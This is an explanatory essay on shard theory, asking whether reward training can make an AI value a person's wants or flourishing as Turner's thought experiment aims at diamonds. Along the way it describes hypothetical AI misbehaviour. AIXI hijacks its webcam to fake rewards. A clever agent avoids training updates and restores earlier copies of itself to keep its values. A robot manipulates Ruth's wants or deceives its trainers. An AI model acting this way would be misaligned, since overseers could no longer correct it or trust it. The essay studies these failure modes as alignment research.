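# Pointing reinforcement learning at people's wants and flourishing rather than at physical objects

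## The question and the ideas behind it

Shard theory is an account of how people, and perhaps AI systems, come to value things. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published it in 2022. Its central claim is that reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it, rather than giving the learner a goal, and that the learner's values build up over many such reinforcements. The theory's best-known worked example is a story in which developers train an AI to value diamonds. It is an open question whether the same process could lead an AI to value something about people, such as what a given person wants, or human flourishing.

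Suppose two robots have each learned, from a large amount of video and text, to predict fairly well what happens around them. A trainer rewards one robot whenever it comes near a diamond and the other for doing what one particular woman, Ruth, wants.

The diamond robot has to tell diamonds from other things, which takes a camera and some experience. If the trainer doubts a stone, a jeweller's tester can help, since diamond conducts heat far better than glass does. Ruth's robot needs a model of Ruth's mind, because a camera image of a cup of tea doesn't show whether she wants it. The robot must infer that from what she says, what she usually drinks, how late it is and perhaps how her morning went. The trainer needs such a model too, because they have to judge what Ruth wanted before giving any reward, and they can get it wrong.

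### Reinforcement, concepts and shards

Reinforcement here means changing an agent's parameters (the adjustable numbers in an artificial network, or the strengths of connections in a brain) so that the computation that preceded a reward becomes more likely to run again. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the theory, illustrates this with friendship. Seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward system. The brain then reinforces the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend the afternoon together or thinking of telling a joke, and those thoughts come more readily afterwards.

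After enough afternoons like that, the person has what Pope and Turner call a shard, a learned influence on decisions that certain situations switch on and that pushes towards certain outcomes. The friendship shard has little effect while its owner fills in a tax return, but much more when the friend calls and sounds low. On this theory, a person's values are a collection of such influences, each with its own triggers, and there need not be a single goal behind them.

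Reward could not do this alone. By the time the friend smiles, the person already knows what a friend is, what jokes are for and roughly how people behave on a free afternoon. That knowledge is in the person's world model, the part of an agent that predicts what is the case and what will happen. The agent learns it largely apart from reward. The world model contains concepts, which are recurring internal representations that stand for a kind of thing, like "diamond" or "what she wants". In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope said that in both people and large AI models, most of the thinking comes from learning to predict, with a little reinforcement on top to direct it. His evidence was that brains learn in a similar way to the best AI systems of the time. The similarity makes his view plausible, but it is far from showing that values form the same way in both.

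Pope also wrote that a value can affect both which plan a person chooses and, less obviously, which plans come to mind at all. When asked how to get somebody's mother out of a burning house, people think of firefighters. They don't think of blowing the house up so that her body lands outside, although that would get her out.

The smile example also shows what can go wrong. A friend who smiles is usually pleased, but people also smile out of politeness, and a photograph of a smile doesn't please the person in it. The smile is a proxy, a feature that accompanies the target in training but may not accompany it elsewhere. Rewarding every smile could strengthen a concern for the friend or merely a liking for smiles, and as long as the friend smiles exactly when she is pleased, the rewards alone do not favour either. In the diamond case, "shiny" is an obvious proxy. For a person's wants, obvious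 proxies include "says she wants it" and "approves of me".

Reinforcement may also bypass concepts. *shard theory is it true for humans*, an essay that checks the theory against textbook psychology, argues that conditioning can work without a concept and does not necessarily create one. A child who enjoys juice becomes more likely to reach for the juice box, whether or not the child forms any idea of juice as worth having. The essay adds that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans probably come from what others tell them and show them. A reflex that drew the diamond robot towards a certain sparkle would be a poor result but still of some use, since sparkle often means diamond. Ruth's robot has less use for such a reflex, because what she wants may be a cup of tea at four and a closed door at five, and no fixed sight or sound could trigger the right response to both. The reward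 has to act on the robot's concept of what Ruth wants, or it will instead reinforce a response to something like her tone of voice.

### Where the diamonds came from

The diamond example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied how to aim a very capable AI at anything at all, rather than from shard theorists. In *Diamond maximizer*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a program that would create as much diamond as possible if run on an impossibly large computer. Assuming unlimited computing power removes engineering limits and leaves only the theoretical problem. *MIRI's Approach*, an overview of the institute's research, uses an imagined computer the size of Jupiter, with an internet connection and robotic factories, to support the claim that brute force alone would not yield a beneficial AI.

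Diamond suited the purpose because it has a precise physical definition. *Diamond maximizer* counts the carbon atoms that share covalent bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms, and scores a whole history of the universe by the total time that carbon atoms spend in that state. None of this depends on human values, which are many, tangled and hard to write down. The complexity of human values therefore can't explain a failure to specify the program, so the problem separates the difficulties of having values like ours from those of having any goal at all.

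A companion article, *ontology identification*, tries to build the diamond maximiser out of AIXI, a theoretical agent with more computing power than its environment could contain. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to what it senses. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs predicted sense data, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds inside an arbitrary program. A designer could instead reward AIXI for webcam images of diamonds, but AIXI would then do best by taking control of the webcam and feeding it pictures. Even with a precisely defined physical target, then, a goal defined over the agent's inputs differs from the one the designer had in mind.

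Turner's 2022 story is also about training an agent to make diamonds, but its goal is easier to meet. The agent has to make a great many diamonds, though not as many as physics allows, and it may have other values too. It also kills everyone in the story, which Turner accepts for the sake of argument because he is testing only whether training can produce the value the trainers intended. Yudkowsky wanted a formula for a mind, while Turner starts with an agent that has already learned to predict the world. He rewards it when it is near diamonds and argues that it will learn to value them through the diamond concept it already has.

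Success on Turner's terms would leave Yudkowsky's problem unsolved. Turner does not mind this much, because he thinks an agent that settles on maximising one simple quantity is an unnatural result of training and extremely hard to get. Similarly, in the human case he aims for an AI that really helps people, among other goals, rather than a perfect maximiser of human values.

He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and he concedes that this was a substantial simplification. He expects such stories to be harder to tell when the target is human values, but he also expects that people will still be able to tell them and that the extra difficulty will not be fundamental. He does not work through a story about human values to show this, only the one about diamonds. Whether he is right depends on what changes when the target is a person instead of a diamond.

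### What changes when the target is a person's wants

Four differences seem to matter most. The first is that a want is a latent variable, meaning a quantity in a model that one infers from observations and never observes directly. A robot does not observe diamond directly either. It receives light that has bounced off a stone, which is why AIXI could cheat with the webcam. A trainer who distrusts the light can scratch the stone, weigh it or test how it conducts heat, all without judging anyone's mind. But every check on what Ruth wants is another inference about her. If the trainer asks whether the tea was what she wanted and she says yes, she may be telling the truth or being kind, or she may have forgotten that she had been hoping for coffee. The problem of saying what such a variable corresponds to in the world is known as the pointers problem.

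Wants also have unclear edges. Diamond has a few doubtful cases too, and *ontology identification* works through one. An agent that values diamond and then learns about neutrons will notice carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and something has to determine whether it counts. The article regards this as exactly analogous to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once people find that a mind has parts and that chimpanzees have only some of them. The logic may well be the same, but carbon-14 is rare and hardly anyone minds how it is classified, whereas doubtful wants come up every day. A smoker craves a cigarette but has asked her friends not to give her one. A writer asks for honest criticism but hopes for praise. An agent that acts on people's wants has to judge which part of the person should prevail in such cases.

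The definition of a concept can also become unclear as the agent learns more. *Ontology identification* imagines programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei, and who define diamond in terms of carbon atoms as basic, indivisible objects. When the AI discovers protons and neutrons, it undergoes an ontology shift, a change in the basic kinds of things in its world model, and the original definition doesn't settle what should now count as carbon. Common sense would carry the value over to nuclei with six protons, but the article reports that nobody had a formula that does the same. In the extreme version of the problem, the agent cannot even consider a universe without basic atoms, and it ends up caring only about very unlikely worlds, such as one where a giant computer built of solid atoms is simulating the physics the agent observes.

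Discoveries of that size are rare in physics. According to the article, trouble should come much earlier, from changes in the most efficient way of representing diamonds. For a model of a person, it should come earlier still. A robot's first concept of what Ruth wants may be just "what Ruth asks for". With more experience, the concept comes to include her hints, her moods, and requests she later regretted. A much better model of her might show several conflicting motives and no single want. Training rewarded the robot under the early concept, so someone has to explain why the robot's value should follow the concept through these revisions, and in the right direction.

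The last difference is that Ruth's robot can change what she wants, whereas a robot that values diamonds can't change what counts as a diamond. If Ruth wants a walk in the hills, the robot can take her there or, with less work, persuade her that she'd rather spend the afternoon on the sofa. Either way, she ends up with what she wants at the time she gets it. Any suggestion, and even the order in which the robot mentions the options, will nudge her a little even without blatant manipulation, so the robot could avoid affecting her wants only by leaving her alone. Progress on the other difficulties can make this one worse, because a better model of Ruth helps the robot predict what would change her mind as well as tell what she wants.

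### One person's wants and human flourishing

"What this person wants" and "human flourishing" are both human-directed concepts, meaning that nobody can apply them without some model of people, but they are quite different things to train towards. A want belongs to one person at one time. Ruth wants tea now, and may not in an hour. At least in clear cases, whether she wants it is a question of fact that a trainer can answer without any theory of how people ought to live. Flourishing is general and evaluative. To say that somebody flourishes is to say that their life is going well, and no amount of data about them settles that without some view of what a good life contains. A man may want his fifth whisky of the evening, but few people would say that this means he is flourishing.

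The four differences therefore affect wants and flourishing unequally. Unclear edges are a much larger problem for flourishing, because people who agree on all the facts of someone's life can disagree about how well it is going. Nobody's complaint about flourishing has the authority that Ruth's has when she says she never wanted tea. But an agent can change what someone wants more easily than what is good for them. Talking the man into a sixth whisky makes him want it but doesn't make it good for him. An agent could still change people's opinions of what flourishing is, and so change the judgements on which trainers base their rewards.

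On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, proposed something close to the wants option to Pope, which was to look for a process that pulls a half-trained AI towards whatever people want. Filan suggested that this makes it less likely that something is left out, because all of a person's desires are still there in the person. Pope replied that he did not think such a process exists. He held, somewhat but not very strongly, that an AI cannot be aligned to an arbitrary goal, and that goals are by-products of how a system learned. He would rather reproduce the process by which people acquire their values, which he compared to copying a painting by hand instead of photographing it. The photograph is better on everything the camera records, but the copyist has some chance of also reproducing things nobody had thought to specify, such as the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint.

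His doubt counts against any method that promises to install whatever goal one likes. It counts less clearly against training an agent on "what Ruth wants", which is a single goal even though what it requires changes with Ruth's wants. The question there is whether reinforcement tends to produce that particular goal. Friendship gives some reason to think it produces something close to it, since people do come to care what their friends want, and will put up with a dull film or a long drive for their sake. But friendship is weaker evidence than it looks, because human friends start with a good deal that the robot may lack, including wants similar to each other's.

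## How reinforcement is supposed to attach to a diamond

Turner's story comes from *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a thought experiment that he did not test by training an AI. He wanted to show that ordinary methods, mostly rewards and a well-chosen set of training situations, could get an AI to value diamonds while it is still fairly stupid and to still value them once it is clever. He made up many of the details so that readers could object to particular steps, and he thought advanced AI would more probably come from language models than from a robot like the one he describes.

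### From watching people to approaching a stone

In Turner's plan, before giving any rewards, developers train a large network to predict images, video and text, with more about diamonds in the data than usual. Turner expects the resulting world model to include the concept "diamond". He relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners who model the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. One reader replied that he vastly overestimated how natural the diamond concept is. If so, the plan fails here, because the later rewards would have no diamond concept to strengthen.

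The developers then give the network a robot body and teach it to move by imitating recordings of people in simulated rooms. It carries the skill over to real rooms. In some recordings, people walk towards diamonds because they want them. This makes the network more likely to form a concept of diamonds, since it will predict those people better if it represents what they want. It also means the robot already walks up to diamonds occasionally before reinforcement begins, which is necessary because reinforcement can only strengthen things that an agent sometimes does.

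The developers now start rewarding the robot when it approaches a diamond. They use a policy gradient method, which uses a batch of attempts to shift every parameter so that rewarded actions become more likely and penalised ones less likely. The network can already recognise a diamond and walk up to things, so Turner expects the easiest change to be a link between the two, roughly "if there is a diamond, move towards it".

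The robot could just as easily learn "move towards gems", "move towards shiny things" or "move towards objects", since all of these would have earned the same rewards. Turner therefore replaces the diamond with other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs, a shiny white non-diamond or a small non-diamond, and penalises the robot for approaching them. These are contrast cases, training situations in which pursuing the target and pursuing a proxy lead to different actions, so that reward can favour one over the other. He would also check which of the network's features respond to a diamond, and adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature distinguishes the rewarded scenes from the others.

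He does all this early because the robot can't yet protect its values from training. So far it has mostly met short, separate scenes, has not learned to string thoughts together over time, and does not know that anyone is training it. A more sophisticated agent that cared about shiny things might leave the sapphire alone just to keep the trainers from changing its values, and then the penalties would never weaken its liking for shiny things. The young robot approaches whatever it is inclined to approach, and the updates change those inclinations.

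### A small model of the update

Four numbers are enough to see what the contrast cases do. Suppose the robot represents each scene by four features, "diamond", "gem", "shiny" and "object", each with a value *f* of 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. Each feature has a weight *w*, which starts at zero. The probability that the robot approaches is

p = sigmoid(sum of w·f)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. After each scene, every weight changes by

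η · R · (a − p) · f

Here *a* is 1 if the robot approached and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the step size. The reward *R* is +1 for approaching a diamond, −1 for approaching anything else and 0 for staying put. This is about the simplest policy gradient. A reward changes only the weights of features that were present, because of the factor *f*, and changes them very little if the robot was almost certain to take the action it took, because of the factor (a − p).

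A diamond is also a gem, a shiny thing and an object, so a diamond scene switches on all four features. With zero weights the robot approaches half the time, and each approach raises every weight by η/2. Four diamond scenes produce two approaches on average and so raise all four weights by η, leaving the "diamond" weight no higher than the other three. If η is 1, the robot will now approach a diamond 98% of the time, a sapphire 95% and a set of chairs 73%.

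If the same batch also includes one of each contrast case, the robot approaches each of those half the time too. An approach lowers the weights of the features present by η/2, an average of η/4 per scene. "Object" is present in all four scenes and loses η. "Shiny" is present with the sapphire and the white object and loses η/2, and "gem" is present only with the sapphire and loses η/4. Over the whole batch, the weight on "diamond" rises by η, "gem" by 0.75η and "shiny" by 0.5η, while the weight on "object" doesn't change.

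That is a start, but the robot is still far from valuing only diamonds. With η at 1, and taking the average change each time, its chances of approaching develop like this:

| | Diamond | Sapphire | White shiny object | Chairs or small object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 batch | 90% | 78% | 62% | 50% |
| After 4 batches | 89% | 50% | 22% | 18% |
| After 10 batches | 94% | 25% | 6% | 5% |

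The robot first becomes more likely to approach sapphires, because each batch has four rewarded gems and only one penalised gem. If training stopped after the first batch, the robot would have a marked tendency to approach them. The odds return to even after four batches. By then the robot nearly always approaches diamonds, so they cause little further change, while every mistaken approach to a sapphire still brings a sizeable correction. After ten batches the weights are about 3.9 for "diamond", 1.7 for "gem", 0.1 for "shiny" and −2.9 for "object", so the robot avoids objects in general, except diamonds. With further batches, "gem" and "shiny" matter less compared with the other two.

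Contrast cases can separate two features only if some case has one without the other. Suppose the robot has a fifth feature, "something the trainer takes for a diamond", which is present in every diamond scene and absent from all the others. It will receive the same updates as "diamond" in every batch, so further training on these scenes will not separate them.

In a real network the developers don't choose the features, and some respond much more strongly than others. If "diamond" had a value of 2 instead of 1, its weight would rise twice as fast and each unit of weight would count double, so its pull after the first rewarded approach would be four times as strong. Turner hopes to use this effect. At the suggestion of his colleague Charles Foster, he proposes putting a label that reads "diamond" under the stone so that the network's diamond concept responds more strongly. The label is another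 proxy, so the trainer would also want to put it under a few sapphires.

### Why Turner thinks he needs no definition

MIRI's version of the problem raises questions such as how pure a diamond has to be and which arrangements of atoms count. Turner thinks his robot doesn't need the answers, because training has given it a link from a concept to an action, and that link contains no definition of a diamond. The more strongly a scene activates the concept, the harder the link pushes the robot forward, so clear examples attract it most. If the link still guides the robot once it has learned to plan, the robot will steer towards futures with many clear examples, and it can do that without settling doubtful cases. Turner adds that some people come to value diamonds although nobody rewarded them very precisely and they weren't born with a definition, so it must be possible.

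For similar reasons, Turner doesn't ask for perfect rewards. If a trainer mistakenly rewards the robot while it is facing a wall, that weakly strengthens something like "turn round at walls", which does little harm. He guesses that the diamond value weakens smoothly as such mistakes add up. This seems reasonable for a robot that chooses among ordinary scenes. A much more capable agent might search for things that activate its diamond concept but that no jeweller would call diamonds, though Turner argues separately that it wouldn't want to.

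Once the robot reliably goes to diamonds, the tasks get harder. It plays simulated chess and solves real mazes, and each task ends with a diamond and a reward. The robot keeps its memory between tasks and continues learning to predict the world, so when it enters a maze, it already expects a diamond at the end. The diamond concept is therefore active while it plans, and the reward strengthens that concept's influence along with whatever solved the maze. Chess and mazes strengthen different skills, but both end with diamonds, so Turner expects the diamond shard to gain the most overall. He also has the trainers penalise the robot for taking two certain diamonds and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which averages two and a half. This is meant to make it care about how many diamonds it gets.

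As the world model improves, a stranger, more efficient concept might replace "diamond". Turner thinks continued reward prevents this by giving the diamond concept "job security". The concept already guides the actions that earn rewards, so the rewards keep strengthening its use and leave little reinforcement for a new concept. The factor (a − p) produces the same effect in the small model. After ten batches, a new feature that always accompanied diamonds would gain only about a fifth as much from each diamond scene as it would have at the start.

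But in each of those scenes it would gain exactly as much as "diamond" does. One commenter made a similar point about networks in general. A training step strengthens every input that would have contributed to the rewarded result, and very large networks may end up promoting all the concepts that fit instead of just the one that came first. So the diamond concept seems fairly unlikely to be displaced while it works well, but other concepts can still join it, and one that did better where "diamond" goes wrong could overtake it. Another commenter worried that rewards might not keep out the alternatives at all, and that only the agent's wish to keep its concept would. Turner agreed that this was possible.

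The agent starts protecting its values at the end of the story, once it is clever enough to understand its own training. It predicts that some updates would make it care less about diamonds, which would lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids plans that would cause those updates. It might set alarms that restore an earlier copy of itself if its values drift. It also has a shard for seeking power, which had been useful in many tasks, and weaker ones for reward, games and human approval. Turner is less confident about this stage than about the early ones, which researchers can study in existing networks.

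### What else the rewards strengthen

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the plan would ultimately fail when the agent reflects on its own values. In *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022), he also raises two objections that apply much earlier. One is that training about diamonds produces a dim robot that heads for diamonds and never learns to think much. To make it think, the developers have to put it in situations that require thought, and their rewards then also strengthen whatever helps with thinking, such as drives to understand the world or to use memory efficiently. These drives may have nothing to do with diamonds.

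In the comments Turner answered that his tasks do call for thought. A trainer can take any difficult task with a clear end, let the agent practise against itself where that makes sense, and put a diamond at the finish. Most of the robot's ability would come from prediction and imitation, and reinforcement would mainly improve how it combines its skills. He compared this with the finding that simple formulas often predict better than human experts, who are good at noticing which facts matter but bad at weighting them. Similarly, a robot might outdo the people whose skills it copied by learning better when to use each one. He conceded that this would take a lot of practice.

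This is a decent answer to the charge that the robot would stay stupid, but it does less to address the robot's other goals. Turner accepts that these would exist and expects them to be weaker than the diamond shard, because diamonds are present in every rewarded task. However, understanding one's surroundings also helps in every task, and by his own account the power-seeking shard grows for that kind of reason. In the small model, a feature such as "working out where I am" would be present at every reward, just as "diamond" is. To separate them, a trainer might include mazes that end at a sapphire, where the robot has to think just as hard but is penalized for arriving. Turner puts his contrast cases before the hard tasks, not among them.

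Soares's other objection is that a trainer who isn't very careful will get goals about glittering things, or stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than diamonds existing. Turner asked why it should be "rather than" and not "in addition to". He agreed that the diamond shard may be hard to form properly and called this a primary way his story could go wrong, but he regarded it as a research question that fairly simple measures might settle.

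Turner's contrast cases address glitter but not nearness, because they change only the object, and the robot ends up next to a diamond in every rewarded scene. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* that a robot trained this way might never think of making diamonds, and might even come to dislike the existence of distant ones. He suggested rewarding it for causing more diamonds to exist. Turner agreed that trainers could add this, but he thought a robot that wanted to acquire diamonds would eventually make them anyway. He himself would like to see Dyson swarms, vast numbers of solar collectors around a star, although nobody has ever rewarded him for building one.

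How much the side values matter depends partly on what a researcher wants to achieve. Soares wants a way to build a mind that cleanly pursues one objective. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* he complains that people answer the diamond maximiser problem with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. Turner has a more modest aim and can accept an agent that also likes glitter. Pope, who also commented, expected roughly this. He predicted many shards that each embody a slightly different idea of a diamond, so that the agent would prefer polished stones to giant slabs of pure diamond. Wentworth doubted that a mixture of shards would lead to mixed behaviour, because if enough of them err in the same direction, they can control what the agent does.

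A few side values of this kind may well be tolerable when the goal is diamonds. But Ruth's robot might also come to like her approval, which would conflict with its concern for what she wants whenever she wanted an honest answer she wouldn't enjoy.

### What makes diamonds an easy target

A reader said that the story hardly mentions the physical properties of diamonds, and asked why "satisfy humans" couldn't replace "approach diamond" throughout. Turner replied that he didn't expect that version to go well as written, even if the diamond version worked. He would want an AI to have a range of values, and "satisfy humans" would probably be a bad choice for its only value concerning people. His reply concerns which values to aim for, but the training also depends on diamonds in ways the swap would disrupt.

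The trainer has to know when there is a diamond in front of the robot. *Diamond maximizer* uses diamond because it has a clear physical definition, which helps, but Wentworth thought that Turner was relying too heavily on that definition. Trainers make mistakes, and the dangerous ones are rewards for things that merely look right. Suppose that each batch in the small model includes a convincing fake, and that the robot has a feature "looks like a diamond" which is present for both the fake and the real stones. If the trainer is fooled, this feature gains 1.25η in the first batch while "diamond" gains η. If the trainer spots the fake and penalises the approach, "looks like a diamond" gains only 0.75η. Wentworth added that the network could easily have such a concept already, because real diamonds and good imitations behave alike in much of the world and people use both in jewellery.

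Turner was not very worried by this. He imagined people watching the robot's approaches between 50 and 1,000 times, which leaves limited room for error, and he expected other rewards to outweigh the occasional reward for a fake, including rewards for collecting diamonds in video games and text adventures. The game rewards are only partly reassuring, since a text adventure contains no real diamond and they may strengthen some broader idea than the mineral. Wentworth allowed that people might label a set of diamond scenes without a single error, though it would be difficult if the set were large and varied. For human values, he thought it very obvious that the trainers would make mistakes.

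The trainer also has to be able to remove the target and leave everything else as it was. This is easy with a diamond on a table, because the robot, the room and the lighting stay the same when the trainer takes the diamond away. But nobody can remove Ruth's wish for tea and leave her words, her expression and the time of day unchanged.

Finally, the trainer has to finish this work before the agent understands that it is in training. *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) explains why the timing is difficult. An agent that starts to reflect on itself too early may lock in crude goals that nobody intended, and one that starts too late may already have learned to exploit flaws in the rewards. The tasks also have to get harder at the right pace. If they are all simple, the agent can get by on rules that never refer to people. If they get hard too fast,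 it may learn something that is better than nothing but wrong, like a chess pupil who plays only against a champion program, earns a point for each captured piece, and learns to trade pieces without ever winning. Turner replied that the acceptable range might be wide and that values might form quite robustly, though he granted that this could be true without anyone being able to know it.

Timing looks even harder when the target is a person's wants. A robot can recognise diamonds long before it understands people, so for a while it has a usable concept of diamonds but cannot understand its trainers' intentions. But understanding what Ruth wants requires a good model of people, so by the time the robot has one, it may also be able to tell what its trainers want to see.

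## What a concept of someone's wants refers to

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic. The man believes a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol, and he is about to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. He wants gin, and he wants what is in the bottle, since he is reaching for it, but it would be very odd to say that he wants petrol.

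Suppose he has a robot like Ruth's. If the robot goes only by his movements, it will pass him the bottle. To do better, it has to know that he thinks the bottle contains gin. It also has to know his aim, because a man who thinks he has found some gin might want to drink it, hide it from his son or pour it down the sink. Even then, he really has two wants, one for gin and one for this bottle, and the robot needs a rule for which to serve when a mistake makes them conflict.

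Williams has such a rule. A desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would satisfy it. The man wants this bottle only because he thinks it holds gin, so that want gives him no reason to drink from it. He still wants gin, but drinking petrol won't satisfy that want. Williams meant the rule to explain what reasons people have, but it suits a helper too.

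Williams adds that if the man does drink, his false belief still explains why, and it shows him acting rationally given that belief. A robot whose world model learns by prediction needs to represent the want he acts on, mistake included, but to help him it needs to represent what he would want if his belief were corrected. The robot might predict perfectly which bottle he will reach for, yet the internal variable it used would be the wrong one for a trainer to strengthen.

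How far the correction should go is also unclear. Williams thinks that deliberation can both add and remove desires. Someone may want a thing only because they haven't pictured it properly, and lose the desire once they do, either alone or through other people's persuasion. A man who dreams of running a pub may lose interest when he imagines cleaning it on Sunday mornings. Should a robot help him buy the pub? Williams says that if a missing fact is too remote, the person doesn't yet have a reason but would have one if they knew it. He doesn't pursue the question of how remote is too remote.

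De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, leaves open a similar case, in which a person values smoking because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health, and would not smoke otherwise. Williams's rule excludes this want, just as it excluded the want to drink the petrol. But the gin drinker would thank the robot after smelling the petrol, whereas the smoker may have heard the facts many times without believing them. A robot that hid the cigarettes would be overruling the smoker based on its own opinion.

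### The pointers problem

The world, a man's model of the world and a robot's model of the man are easy to confuse. Suppose a bottle holds petrol but the man thinks it holds gin. If the robot's model of him is accurate, it includes this false belief. The robot can also be wrong about the man while being right about the bottle. For example, it may know that the bottle holds petrol but assume that he knows this too and wants the petrol for his lawnmower, and so hand him the bottle.

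John Wentworth, who raised the worry about fake diamonds, works out what this means for values in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He models a person as an ideal reasoner with a world model made of variables *X* and a utility function *u*, which measures how good each state of those variables is. The person picks the action *a* with the highest

E[u(X) | do(a)]

which is the average utility that their own model predicts if they do *a*. Ruth has to infer nearly all the variables in *X*, such as trees, cars and a nephew who enjoys his new job, so her values are a function of latent variables in her own model.

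Her values also concern the real state of those things, not her estimate of it. Ruth wants her nephew to be happy. If a robot talked him into sounding cheerful on the phone, her estimate would improve but he would be no happier, and she might never find out. Wentworth gives the example of someone who went missing ten years ago. One can hope that this person is living happily without ever learning whether they are.

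People also value things they never think about, such as the happiness of strangers. A comment on a follow-up to Wentworth's essay explains how. If utility is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …, and a decision affects only X₃, then the person only needs to compare values of f(X₃). Ruth could therefore care about somebody in Mumbai without ever working out how much.

Finally, some variables may match nothing. If Ruth wants her mother's ghost to be content, and there are no ghosts, a robot can't make the ghost content, and making Ruth believe it is content would not give her what she wanted. The pointers problem therefore includes whether a latent variable corresponds to anything, in the world or in another model, and what "corresponds" means. Wentworth thinks some variables clearly do correspond to something. Trees form a pattern that an alien could recognise too, because examining one tree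 tells you about others. The same is presumably true of diamonds.

Wentworth describes what happens if an AI ignores the difference between the actual world and a person's estimate of it. The AI shows the person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower when mass graves appear in the news but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out, so the AI learns that the person likes killings to stay out of the news. Ranking the AI's possible actions instead would help only if the person could foresee their results. The person's model of the world may be too inaccurate for that, or may lack any concept of the results, as a premodern thinker may have had no concept of genetic engineering. If the AI adopts the person's model, it inherits their mistakes, but a better model may not include the things they care about.

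Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, found that readers were interpreting the problem in several ways. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), he takes Wentworth's main concern to be the mismatch between two models and separates it from four related problems. First, people can't evaluate their values precisely, so it is hard to say what evaluating them better would mean. Second, a designer can give a system only a little information for finding human values. Third, the same behaviour fits more than one set of values. Fourth, a system that serves people's values while still unsure of them may have an incentive to change them into something easier to satisfy.

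Demski's example of a mismatch is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep, but many psychologists think there are only the symptoms, which make one another worse. People might be able to think of depression only as one thing and want to be rid of it, while an AI understands every symptom and the links between them but has no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't aim to convince people that they are cured, and it shouldn't adopt their cruder model either.

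Wentworth suggested translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and proposes starting from the person who wants help. That person can come to believe that the AI's estimate of depression is more accurate than their own, just as they might trust a psychiatrist with a research doctorate and a Nobel Prize over themselves. The AI's estimate should be judged by whether the person thinks it matches reality. If it instead had to match the person's own estimate, the AI could succeed by fooling them. This seems right, though it relies on the person being able to tell a good expert from one who only seems good.

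Demski also revises the ghost example, since on its face there is nothing to worry about if ghosts don't exist. He imagines people whose whole morality rests on pleasing their ancestors' ghosts, including their reasons not to lie or kill. On learning that ghosts don't exist, they might keep their values and drop the explanation, drop every value they had explained by ghosts, or keep only some. They wouldn't trust their first reaction and would want help thinking it through. One commenter, arguing from shard theory, was less concerned because few of a person's shards take ghosts as an input, so most, such as the one for protecting family, would keep working as before. That is plausible for most people, but hardly for those Demski describes.

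The robot can represent Ruth as believing in a ghost without including a ghost in its own model of the world. Similarly, it can have the goal of serving her wants before it knows what they are. A commenter on Demski's essay favoured teaching something like this goal first, because a system that understood its task as learning people's values would be easier to correct later. The shard theorist wasn't sure that such an unusual goal would be easier to instil than a more familiar one, such as that people should have plenty of resources and use them freely and wisely for their own purposes. The familiar goal is close to flourishing, and people actually have it.

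### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

An observer may not be able to tell whether a person who lights incense for their ancestors does it for the ghosts, to fit in with the neighbours or because they like the smell. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour *p(R)* and has to work out both *p* and *R* from it.

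Suppose that Ruth can have tea or coffee, and takes tea. At least three descriptions fit.

| What Ruth wants | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | She picks what she wants most | Tea |
| Coffee | She picks what she wants least | Tea |
| Neither in particular | She picks tea whatever she wants | Tea |

The planner in the bottom row ignores the reward function, so it fits every reward function. For any behaviour and any set of aims, then, some planner produces that behaviour from those aims. Watching Ruth for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, presumably including what she would say if asked.

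A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the silly descriptions in the second and third rows, at least on the measure Armstrong and Mindermann used, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. These descriptions are among the simplest, because a program can build them from the behaviour itself in a line or two. The description with every aim reversed is about as simple as the right one, because it needs only two extra minus signs, one for the aims and one for the planner.

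They argue, but don't prove, that the right description is much longer because it has to record details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right description is the shortest. Even so, it seems safe to conclude that simplicity alone won't identify what Ruth wants.

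Their poker example is harder to dismiss than the coffee drinker who always picks tea. Alice holds two kings and has a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds both remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he holds the tens. Calling makes sense for either aim, though the two are opposites.

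Outsiders could probably find out by watching Alice on other evenings, especially when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but point out that such observers already assume a lot about how people pursue their aims. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they hold that nobody can get them from observation alone. Looking inside Alice's head could also help. If her decision used a variable for the odds and none for Bob's manner, and observers knew which variable was which, she would seem to be after the money.

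### Assumptions that narrow it down

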